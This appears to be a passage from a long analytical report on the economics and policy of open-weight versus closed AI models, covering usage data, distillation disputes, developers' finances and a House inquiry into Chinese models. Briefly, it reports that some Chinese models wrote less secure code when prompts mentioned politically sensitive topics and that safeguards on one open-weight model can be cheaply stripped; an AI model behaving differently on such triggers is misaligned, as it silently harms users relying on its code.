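An open-weight model that scores 90 percent as high as a closed model can make many more mistakes. If the closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the open-weight model answers 72 correctly, so it makes 28 mistakes instead of 20, or 40 percent more.

Differences in test scores don't fully explain why customers use closed models more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open-weight models got 63 to 88 percent less use than closed models with similar scores, and the gap remained when they also controlled for price. But when they let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

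### How the savings estimate works

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to better and cheaper open-weight models. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open-weight model with a higher test score and a lower price. If they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's tokens moved to it and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price.

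GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 0.67 on the science test, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 0.75. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen cuts the bill for a billion input tokens from $2,000 to $180.

They repeated this for all four tests and for three ways of choosing among suitable open-weight models. The savings ranged from 57 to 80 percent of spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6 percent. Applying the median to an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion (0.706 × $35.1 billion). Other estimates of the market's size and the savings rate put the total between $20 billion and $48 billion.

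The percentage is more reliable than the dollar total. Customers spent an estimated $182 million on models through OpenRouter in 2025, so each dollar saved there counts as more than $190 in the worldwide total. The estimate of the worldwide market starts from $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and it is right only if spending in the second half was about three times as high.

Even on OpenRouter, customers could not have kept all of the savings. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* It also assumes both models need the same number of tokens and ignores discounts for cached text.

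Models with equal test scores can differ in value to a customer. A software company cares whether a model follows its instructions and leaves working code alone, and a science quiz measures neither. GPT-4.1's customers may have had good reasons of this kind to keep paying more, or they may have wasted money because they had never heard of Qwen. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these explanations, and they present the total as the implied value of everything that price and test scores leave out.

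Not all the savings are specific to open weights. Nagle and Yue note that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. They also estimated how much more users of open-weight models would pay if they had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra cost worldwide was between $350 million and $1.23 billion. It was not higher partly because cheap closed models were already available.

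Customers even pay extra for one closed model over another. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test without its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that customers still used Claude more, although Gemini had only just come out. Both models came from large American companies that customers could hold to a contract, so worries about open weights can't be the reason. Either Claude was better in ways the test didn't measure, or its customers were slow to switch.

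### Does a lower price bring more use?

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws on records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Across models, a 10 percent lower average cost was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about five times as much per token as a version of DeepSeek V3 but had roughly twice the use.

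They conclude that demand responds little to price, but the chart is weak evidence for this because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues found a similar problem in data on hosts of open-weight models. Across all models, a 1 percent lower price went with 0.55 percent more use, but the figure doubled to about 1.1 percent when they compared hosts selling the same model.

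That estimate covers customers choosing between hosts, who can switch without changing models. It does not measure how many customers would leave Claude for Kimi if Anthropic raised its prices. The price cuts of 2026 should make that number easier to estimate.

### Where a new model's customers come from

Another way to measure competition is to see which models people use less when a new one appears. Fradkin looked at three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became very popular without a visible drop in the use of similar models, which suggests it attracted new work.

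Demirer and colleagues extended this to six releases on OpenRouter and found a similar pattern. Use of Claude 3.7 replaced use of its predecessor almost one for one. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a very large share within a week, helped by free access in a popular coding tool, while use of the other leading models continued on trend.

Fradkin takes this as a sign that models differ *horizontally* as well as *vertically*. All customers rank vertical differences, such as accuracy, the same way. Horizontal differences are matters of taste or fit, so two customers facing the same prices can choose different models. These differences affect profits because no developer can have the best model all the time. A developer whose customers prefer its model's style, or have built their tools around it, can keep charging a premium after a rival overtakes it on tests.

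The method could easily miss some switching. Daily use on OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, so a model could lose many customers to a rival and still show no fall in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, for instance, growth in use of DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 levelled off. All six new models on OpenRouter were also closed, so these cases provide little evidence of how many customers an open-weight release takes from closed developers.

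### Using several models at once

A customer can use both open and closed models. Economists call buying from several competing suppliers at once "multi-homing". With AI models, it often means sending hard tasks to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap one.

Suppose a company has 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, and each task costs $1 with a closed model or $0.10 with an open one. Using the closed model for everything costs $1,000. Using it only for the hard tasks, and the open model for the rest, costs $200 + $80 = $280. The closed model then does 20 percent of the tasks but accounts for 71 percent of the spending. Its developer loses 80 percent of its revenue from this customer but keeps the tasks for which the customer is least willing to accept a weaker model. This is one reason closed developers can lose a large share of tokens without having to cut the price of their best model.

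Tasks differ in how capable a model they need. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 0.32 for translation. The best available model scored over 0.7.

It is less clear whether companies were dividing their work this way in 2025. Fradkin found that popular coding tools such as Cline and Roo Code used a mix of models, but each tool has many users, who may each prefer a single model. Demirer and colleagues had better data, from companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of these companies still used a single model over 90 percent of the time. They were probably trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time,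 and its records don't include models that companies bought elsewhere.

Dividing work between models has since become easier. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers moving simpler tasks to cheaper open-weight models, and lists Vercel, Cursor and Databricks among the companies that now build model routing into their products.

### The shift in 2026

Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 and 23 percent by late July, according to Taboga's estimates from OpenRouter data. Weekly use of these models nearly tripled in those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, but weekly use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion.

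Not all of those other models are open-weight. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share at 69.1 percent of the tokens attributed to a named model in one week of mid-2026. This fits Taboga's figures, which imply a share of at most 77 percent. It also fits Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's weekly rankings to show that Chinese open-weight developers already had more than half of the nine largest vendors' tokens by April.

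The exact percentage is less reliable than the direction, since studies of OpenRouter disagree even about 2025. Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share at 45 percent in August 2025, while Nagle and Yue put it at no more than about 30 percent that month. The two studies may have treated free use differently. Free offers can change the totals a lot, and Dataconomy reports that such offers in coding tools added to the token count of MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model.

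Open-weight models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue. If they handle 69 percent of tokens and closed models cost eight times as much per token, as in summer 2025, closed models still earn (31 × 8) ÷ (31 × 8 + 69), or 78 percent, of the revenue. If closed models cost only three times as much, they earn 57 percent.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles around 1 percent or less of paid model use worldwide. Azure processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in nearly the whole year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and more than half of their use is for programming. Its data exclude ChatGPT use, as well as companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run open-weight models on their own machines.

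Nagle and Yue argued that people who choose a marketplace built for switching are more willing than most to try open-weight models, so the share of these models elsewhere was probably even lower than 20 percent. By the same reasoning, the 2026 shift toward them is probably smaller in the rest of the market. The shift still shows that the preference for closed models was less fixed than it looked in 2025, at least among customers who can switch easily. Use of closed models kept growing, so much of the change came from new work rather than from customers leaving.

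### What investors expected

If investors had expected open-weight releases to destroy closed developers' profits, the value of those developers should have fallen sharply after a strong release. Taboga compares share price movements around two such releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
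| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, so Nvidia's stock fell most. That fear proved wrong, at least over the following year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026.

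Moonshot made no such claim about costs for Kimi K3, which sold at close to the prices of leading closed models. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers that publish weights, fell the most. Taboga attributes this to their selling much the same thing as Moonshot, with little else to protect them. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved.

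Taboga argues from this that open weights shift profits within the industry rather than eliminating them. Companies that control distribution, computing capacity or customer relationships can still earn money when the model becomes cheap, as many software companies did after free alternatives such as Linux spread in the 1990s.

The market data support this only weakly. Both periods were during earnings season, and the second coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not separate these effects from those of the releases. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Share prices react only to surprises, so investors who already expected strong open-weight competition had no reason to sell when it arrived.

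Alphabet, Meta and the OpenAI futures also fell by more than the Nasdaq 100 when K3 came out. Investors may well have expected Moonshot to take some of the closed developers' profits, but nothing in these prices suggests that they expected it to take most of them.

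## Who pays to train models that anyone can copy

The hypothetical developer from the first section spent $100 million on training and had to sell 50 trillion tokens at $3 per million to break even. Computing accounted for $1 of that price. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day and competing hosts push the price down to $1.20, it earns 20 cents per million tokens above its computing cost. Even if it kept every customer, it would recover only $10 million of the $100 million.

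The developer can recover more of the training bill by delaying release. If it sells the first 20 trillion tokens at $3 per million before publishing the weights, it earns $40 million above its computing cost. If it then keeps a third of the remaining sales at $1.20 per million, it earns another $2 million. That leaves $58 million of the training bill to cover, so release makes sense only if it brings in at least that much profit from something else.

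A little-known developer gives up much less by releasing its weights. If it could sell only 5 trillion tokens as a closed model, it would recover just $10 million, so even a small benefit from release could be worth more.

### Reasons to release anyway

Some companies make the money back on products that customers buy along with the model, as Nvidia does with its chips. Alibaba publishes Qwen weights and charges customers to run the models on its own cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as its main example. The developer above could cover its $58 million with $290 million of extra cloud sales at a 20 percent profit margin. Alibaba's position is weaker than Nvidia's because customers can run Qwen on another cloud, while most of those clouds still need Nvidia's chips. A company with popular applications can also afford to give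 a model away. Tencent, for example, earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments.

Releasing a model's weights can also attract outside developers, whose work shows the owner what the model is good for and where it fails. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen in August 2026.

A company that is behind its competitors can use open weights to win customers who would otherwise not consider it. For example, an American firm that won't send its data to a Chinese company can run Kimi K3 through an American host. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that K3 has been making inroads in the United States.

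Releasing a model's weights can also reduce a rival's profits. McGraw Hill suggests this as a possible motive for Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, while some of its competitors depend on charging for access to models. Such a release is hard to aim at a particular rival. The release of Kimi K3, for example, seems to have worried investors in other open-weight developers more than those betting on OpenAI or Anthropic.

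Governments sometimes pay part of the cost. The European Union's AI Factories programme gives developers access to supercomputers, though this support isn't specific to open-weight models. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS urged American policymakers to help develop safe open-weight models at home rather than leave that market to Chinese developers. Alderson raises the possibility that the Chinese state subsidises its open-weight developers, as many people assume, but offers no evidence for it.

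### A formal model of openness

Xu and colleagues have built a formal model of how open a developer should be. It has an established developer (the incumbent), a rival developer that arrives later (the entrant), a company that builds an application on one of their models (the deployer), and the application's users. Events happen in this order:

1. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use, and a level of openness, written η.
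2. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the incumbent's model. More work makes a better application, which users then use more.
3. The entrant offers a rival model of similar ability at the low fee.
4. The deployer stays or switches, adapts the model it has chosen, and users respond again.

Openness here covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. Reaching application quality *Q* costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), where *c* is a constant and η is the incumbent's openness, so raising η from 0 to 1 halves the cost. Openness also has a drawback for the incumbent, because the deployer can reuse what the incumbent publishes. If the deployer later switches to the entrant's model, the incumbent's earlier openness divides the cost of adapting that model by 1 + η too.

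Accumulated use works in the incumbent's favour. By running the application, the deployer collects user feedback and learns where the model tends to fail, which divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model again by 1 + kQ. Xu and colleagues call this a data flywheel, and *k* measures its strength. The data don't make the underlying model any better, and in the basic version they don't help the deployer adapt the entrant's model. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open up fully, since no later rival can benefit. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if

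kQ ≥ η

where both *Q* and η are the values from the first period.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. In "Harvest", it charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. In "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which increases use and therefore learning, so it can keep the deployer while restricting openness less.

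The table uses the same values as several of the paper's charts. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, *c* is 1, and openness can be at most 1.5. The middle columns give the incumbent's profit over both periods.

| Flywheel strength, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
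| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When the deployer learns little from use, the incumbent can't keep the deployer at a reasonable cost, so the incumbent opens fully. When learning is at 0.20, keeping the deployer is just worthwhile, and openness drops sharply. At 0.25, learning is strong enough to keep the deployer even though the incumbent publishes most of what it could.

An incumbent that owns the application and always runs it on its own model opens the model fully, because it has no outside deployer to lose. This describes companies such as Tencent better than Moonshot, which depends more on selling access.

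Forcing every developer to open its model fully can backfire. At *k* = 0.25, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer under such a rule, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call the outcome an "openness trap" when the resulting loss exceeds the second-period gain from a rival that is easier to adapt. With these numbers, the trap appears only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. Below that range, the rule either helps or changes nothing.

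A small subsidy for deployers can also increase or reduce openness. Some incumbents respond by moving from Defend to Harvest and opening their models fully. Others move from Dominate to Defend, publish less and raise their fee by more than the subsidy.

The economic model leaves out the cost of training and takes both developers' abilities as given, so it explains what a developer does with a finished AI model but not whether anyone will pay to train the next one. It also assumes that only the developer sells access to its model. Under a permissive licence, hosts would sell the same model for less, so an incumbent could keep charging Harvest's high fee only if customers preferred to buy from the developer. Otherwise it would need a licence that restricts large resellers, as Kimi K3's does.

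Nobody has measured *k* in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and a competing one to new tasks.

### How distillation lowers the cost of catching up

A closed developer keeps its model's weights private, but it has to sell the model's answers, and competitors can learn from those. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers and trains a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to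 further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Generating worked solutions with a model can cost far less than paying experts to write them. At $100 each, 5,000 expert solutions would cost $500,000. If a model needs 5,000 tokens per solution, the same number costs $500 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens.

But distillation can't copy everything the teacher model can do, and the student model's developer still needs advanced chips. Alderson adds that distillation works only if the developer already has a strong base model to train.

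Developers may have less incentive to build the best model if rivals can match it sooner. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 million a week while its model is the best. A $200 million training run would bring in $270 million if rivals took 27 weeks to catch up, but only $130 million, a loss, if they took 13. Nagle and Yue found that the average catch-up time on a science test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025, though nobody knows how much of that fall came from distillation.

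The effect could also go the other way, since a leader that stops improving soon loses even its short advantage. The investor Tunguz argues that competition usually speeds up innovation, citing OpenAI's cuts to serving costs and a new design that Moonshot introduced in Kimi. Closed developers are still investing heavily. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed up for $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, which suggests that it doesn't expect to lose most of the return to rivals who copy its models.

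Distillation may also harm the developers who use it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave them dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says the companies got around regional restrictions through middlemen known as "transfer stations" and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

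The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development and lowers training costs. They allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

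China rejected the charges the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July, when they told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

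Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so part of the dispute is about breach of contract. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, however, called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

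Public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which has published its own figures on campaigns against Claude, measured this contribution. The agencies' lists of distilled models also need careful reading. DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and can't have helped train its original version. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence. A better test would be to train the same model with and without a teacher model's answers and compare the results, but only the developers have the data to do that for their own models.

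Borrowing also happens in the other direction. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The main difference is that these developers have permission.

The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a provider flagged a customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

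### Will developers keep publishing their best models?

In the spring of 2026, open release seemed to be declining. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April it launched Muse Spark only through its own applications and a programming interface. Alibaba was releasing some models first through its own service and others only there. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Mistral also attached conditions to commercial use. DeepSeek, by contrast, loosened its terms.

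Several large releases followed in July. The American start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15 under the Apache 2 licence. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the next day, and on July 19 Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot and Alibaba both published their models' weights that month.

The return was only partial. Moonshot's terms for large resellers, its two weeks of exclusive sales of K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.4 all bring in some of the money that the developers would lose by releasing their models immediately and without restrictions. In the example at the start of this section, the developer recovered $42 million from selling tokens, $40 million of it during the period of exclusive sales.

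Catching up is probably the least durable motive for releasing weights. A developer that is far behind gives up few sales by publishing its weights, but it has more to lose once customers will pay full price for its model. New challengers can take its place, although each needs a more expensive training run than the last. Alderson worries that only a handful of companies will be able to afford these runs, and that most of them will stop publishing their weights.

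The supply of small and mid-sized open-weight models looks fairly secure, because they cost less to train and because chip and cloud companies will still have reason to pay for them. The supply of open-weight models close to the best closed ones is much less certain, because it depends on a few companies that can decide to withhold the weights of any new model.

### Can closed developers afford low prices?

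OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). These figures imply that costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted losses exclude share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*).

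OpenAI's losses include the cost of training new models, employing research staff and serving free ChatGPT users, so they do not show that the company sells tokens for less than they cost to produce. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives price cuts as one reason for the company's renewed growth, so the cuts may have increased revenue overall.

Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, but its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

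Anthropic's average price was probably well above the cost of serving its models in the first half of 2026. It took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if all of that computing had gone to serving customers and none to training, revenue would have been 1.8 times its cost. These figures predate the price cuts of late summer, and some individual products could still lose money.

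Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to raise prices soon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. He attributes its reported $80 billion loss to an accounting revaluation, because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value with the company. However, he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing quickly. OpenAI depends more on outside money, and in November it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

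If investors stopped covering closed developers' losses, those developers would have to charge more or train less. Existing open-weight models would stay cheap, but they would do less and less to hold down the prices of closed models unless someone paid to train their successors.

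## Who gains access, and where control stays concentrated

Access to AI can mean being able to afford a model, run it on one's own machines, adapt it to one's own work, or keep using it after a supplier withdraws. Open weights help with all four, but running and adapting a model take hardware and skills that many users don't have.

### Four kinds of access

| | Closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on own machines |
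|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable use | Yes, for small models | Yes, for most models | Only with a small model or a heavy workload |
| Running it oneself | No | No | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Adapting it | As far as the developer allows | As far as the host allows | Yes, with data and skilled staff |
| Continued use if a supplier withdraws | No | Usually, by moving to another host | Yes, while the hardware lasts |

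A company usually spends more running a large model itself than buying tokens from a host. The eight-chip machine that Kimi K3 needs rents for about $60,000 a month. If Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on the same machine, that money would buy 1,500 of the archive jobs from earlier sections at a host's price of $40 each, or about 50 a day. A company with less work than that pays extra for control, even before it hires someone to maintain the machine. Small models need much less hardware, and some run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

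The extra cost can be worth paying. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a 2024 analysis by the US government's telecommunications agency, suggests that healthcare and education providers may especially value control over sensitive data. It also mentions that established developers can cut off start-ups that threaten them, unless those start-ups hold the weights.

A downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones, so its owner still depends on someone publishing the next one. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

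### Small firms, researchers and countries without leading developers

Open weights let a small firm build a product without training a model or asking a developer's permission. In July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups told the Trump administration that banning Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of them out of business, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories, who included the start-up investor Y Combinator, have an interest in cheap models, so their figure is not an independent estimate.

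Open weights let researchers run experiments that require looking inside a model or changing it, which low prices alone don't make possible. Few researchers could train a large model themselves. NTIA contrasted leading universities, which had hundreds of advanced chips in 2024, with Meta, which planned to have 350,000 by the end of that year. With published weights, a university can test a model for bias or find ways to run it more efficiently. The Shanghai researchers in the previous section, for example, could buy answers from OpenAI's o1, but they needed Qwen's weights to train a model on those answers. Researchers still can't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data when the developer keeps the data private.

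Countries without leading developers can use imported models to raise productivity, but the OECD expects them to receive only a limited share of the profits from developing AI. They are also exposed to export controls, price rises and service interruptions. Many languages are not supported by most models, and models often perform much worse in the supported ones than in English. A local company can train an open-weight model further on its own language, which a foreign developer might not find profitable.

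Relying on foreign models can be politically awkward, as it has been in India. Sarvam, which has backing to build a national model, drew criticism in November for reselling DeepSeek (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Customers in India may well get a better model this way than Sarvam could train alone, but India still depends on a foreign developer for the next version. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China deliberately seeks widespread use of its models abroad and favours cheap open-weight models for this reason.

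A congressional investigation found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year to November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough guide to adoption, since a company can download a model many times while testing it or just once to serve millions of people.

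### What the House investigation found

The same investigation provides unusually detailed evidence about individual companies. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. The committees were then worried about data security, censorship and distillation, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July the committees added the delivery company DoorDash. On November 20 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, published a joint report.

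Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the underlying model.

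Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their use of Chinese AI therefore doesn't appear in developers' revenue, and the OpenRouter figures in earlier sections don't include it either.

The chairs attribute adoption to low cost, easy customisation, performance close to that of the best American models, and a lack of American alternatives. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Price probably matters less than it did when the inquiry began, since GPT-6 Luna now costs less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Luna doesn't suit companies that want to run and modify a model themselves.

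### The chairs' security concerns

Committee chairs Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think Chinese models could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

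They also believe Beijing wants this dependence. They cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Licences for large users are already getting stricter, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

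Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This flaw would matter a great deal in a coding tool, but the finding doesn't show that Composer 2 has it. The chairs also warn that hackers can cheaply strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model.

The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing. A July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers. These requirements are evidence of ties between the developers and the military, but not that a copy on an American server is unsafe. American companies use some of the same model families, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

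### What they recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations. The most restrictive would bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions in the federal cases. To show where the models are in use, the chairs want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

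The Republican chairs propose a national open-weight initiative to build up an alternative to Chinese models. In an appeal to President Trump, reported by Reuters and carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they ask the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have its agencies use those developers' products. They also propose sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, working with allies, and scrutinising American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese developers.

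Part of this agenda was already under way. The Star reported in September that Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Reuters also reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

### The case against the restrictions

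The start-ups' July letters opposed a broad ban, which the chairs did not later propose. The signatories asked for targeted safeguards and warned that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent their own letters days later, arguing that premature regulation of open models would stifle competition and push innovation overseas. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft is neutral, because both earn money when customers run open models.

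The narrower proposals face different objections. The comparison with Huawei is weak on removal, because Chinese models can be easier to replace than Huawei's equipment. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. A Chinese developer also cannot switch off a downloaded model or raise its price. But DoorDash has plenty of engineers, and a small water utility might find replacement much harder.

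A ban that applies to government contract work could also affect the private market, because a software company may not want to maintain separate versions of its product for government and private customers. The effect on prices would depend on the job. A contractor that could no longer use Kimi for the archive job could still buy GPT-6.1 Sol for the same $40. A contractor that needs to adapt a strong model on its own machines would have to settle for a lower-ranked American model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Thinking Machines' Inkling.

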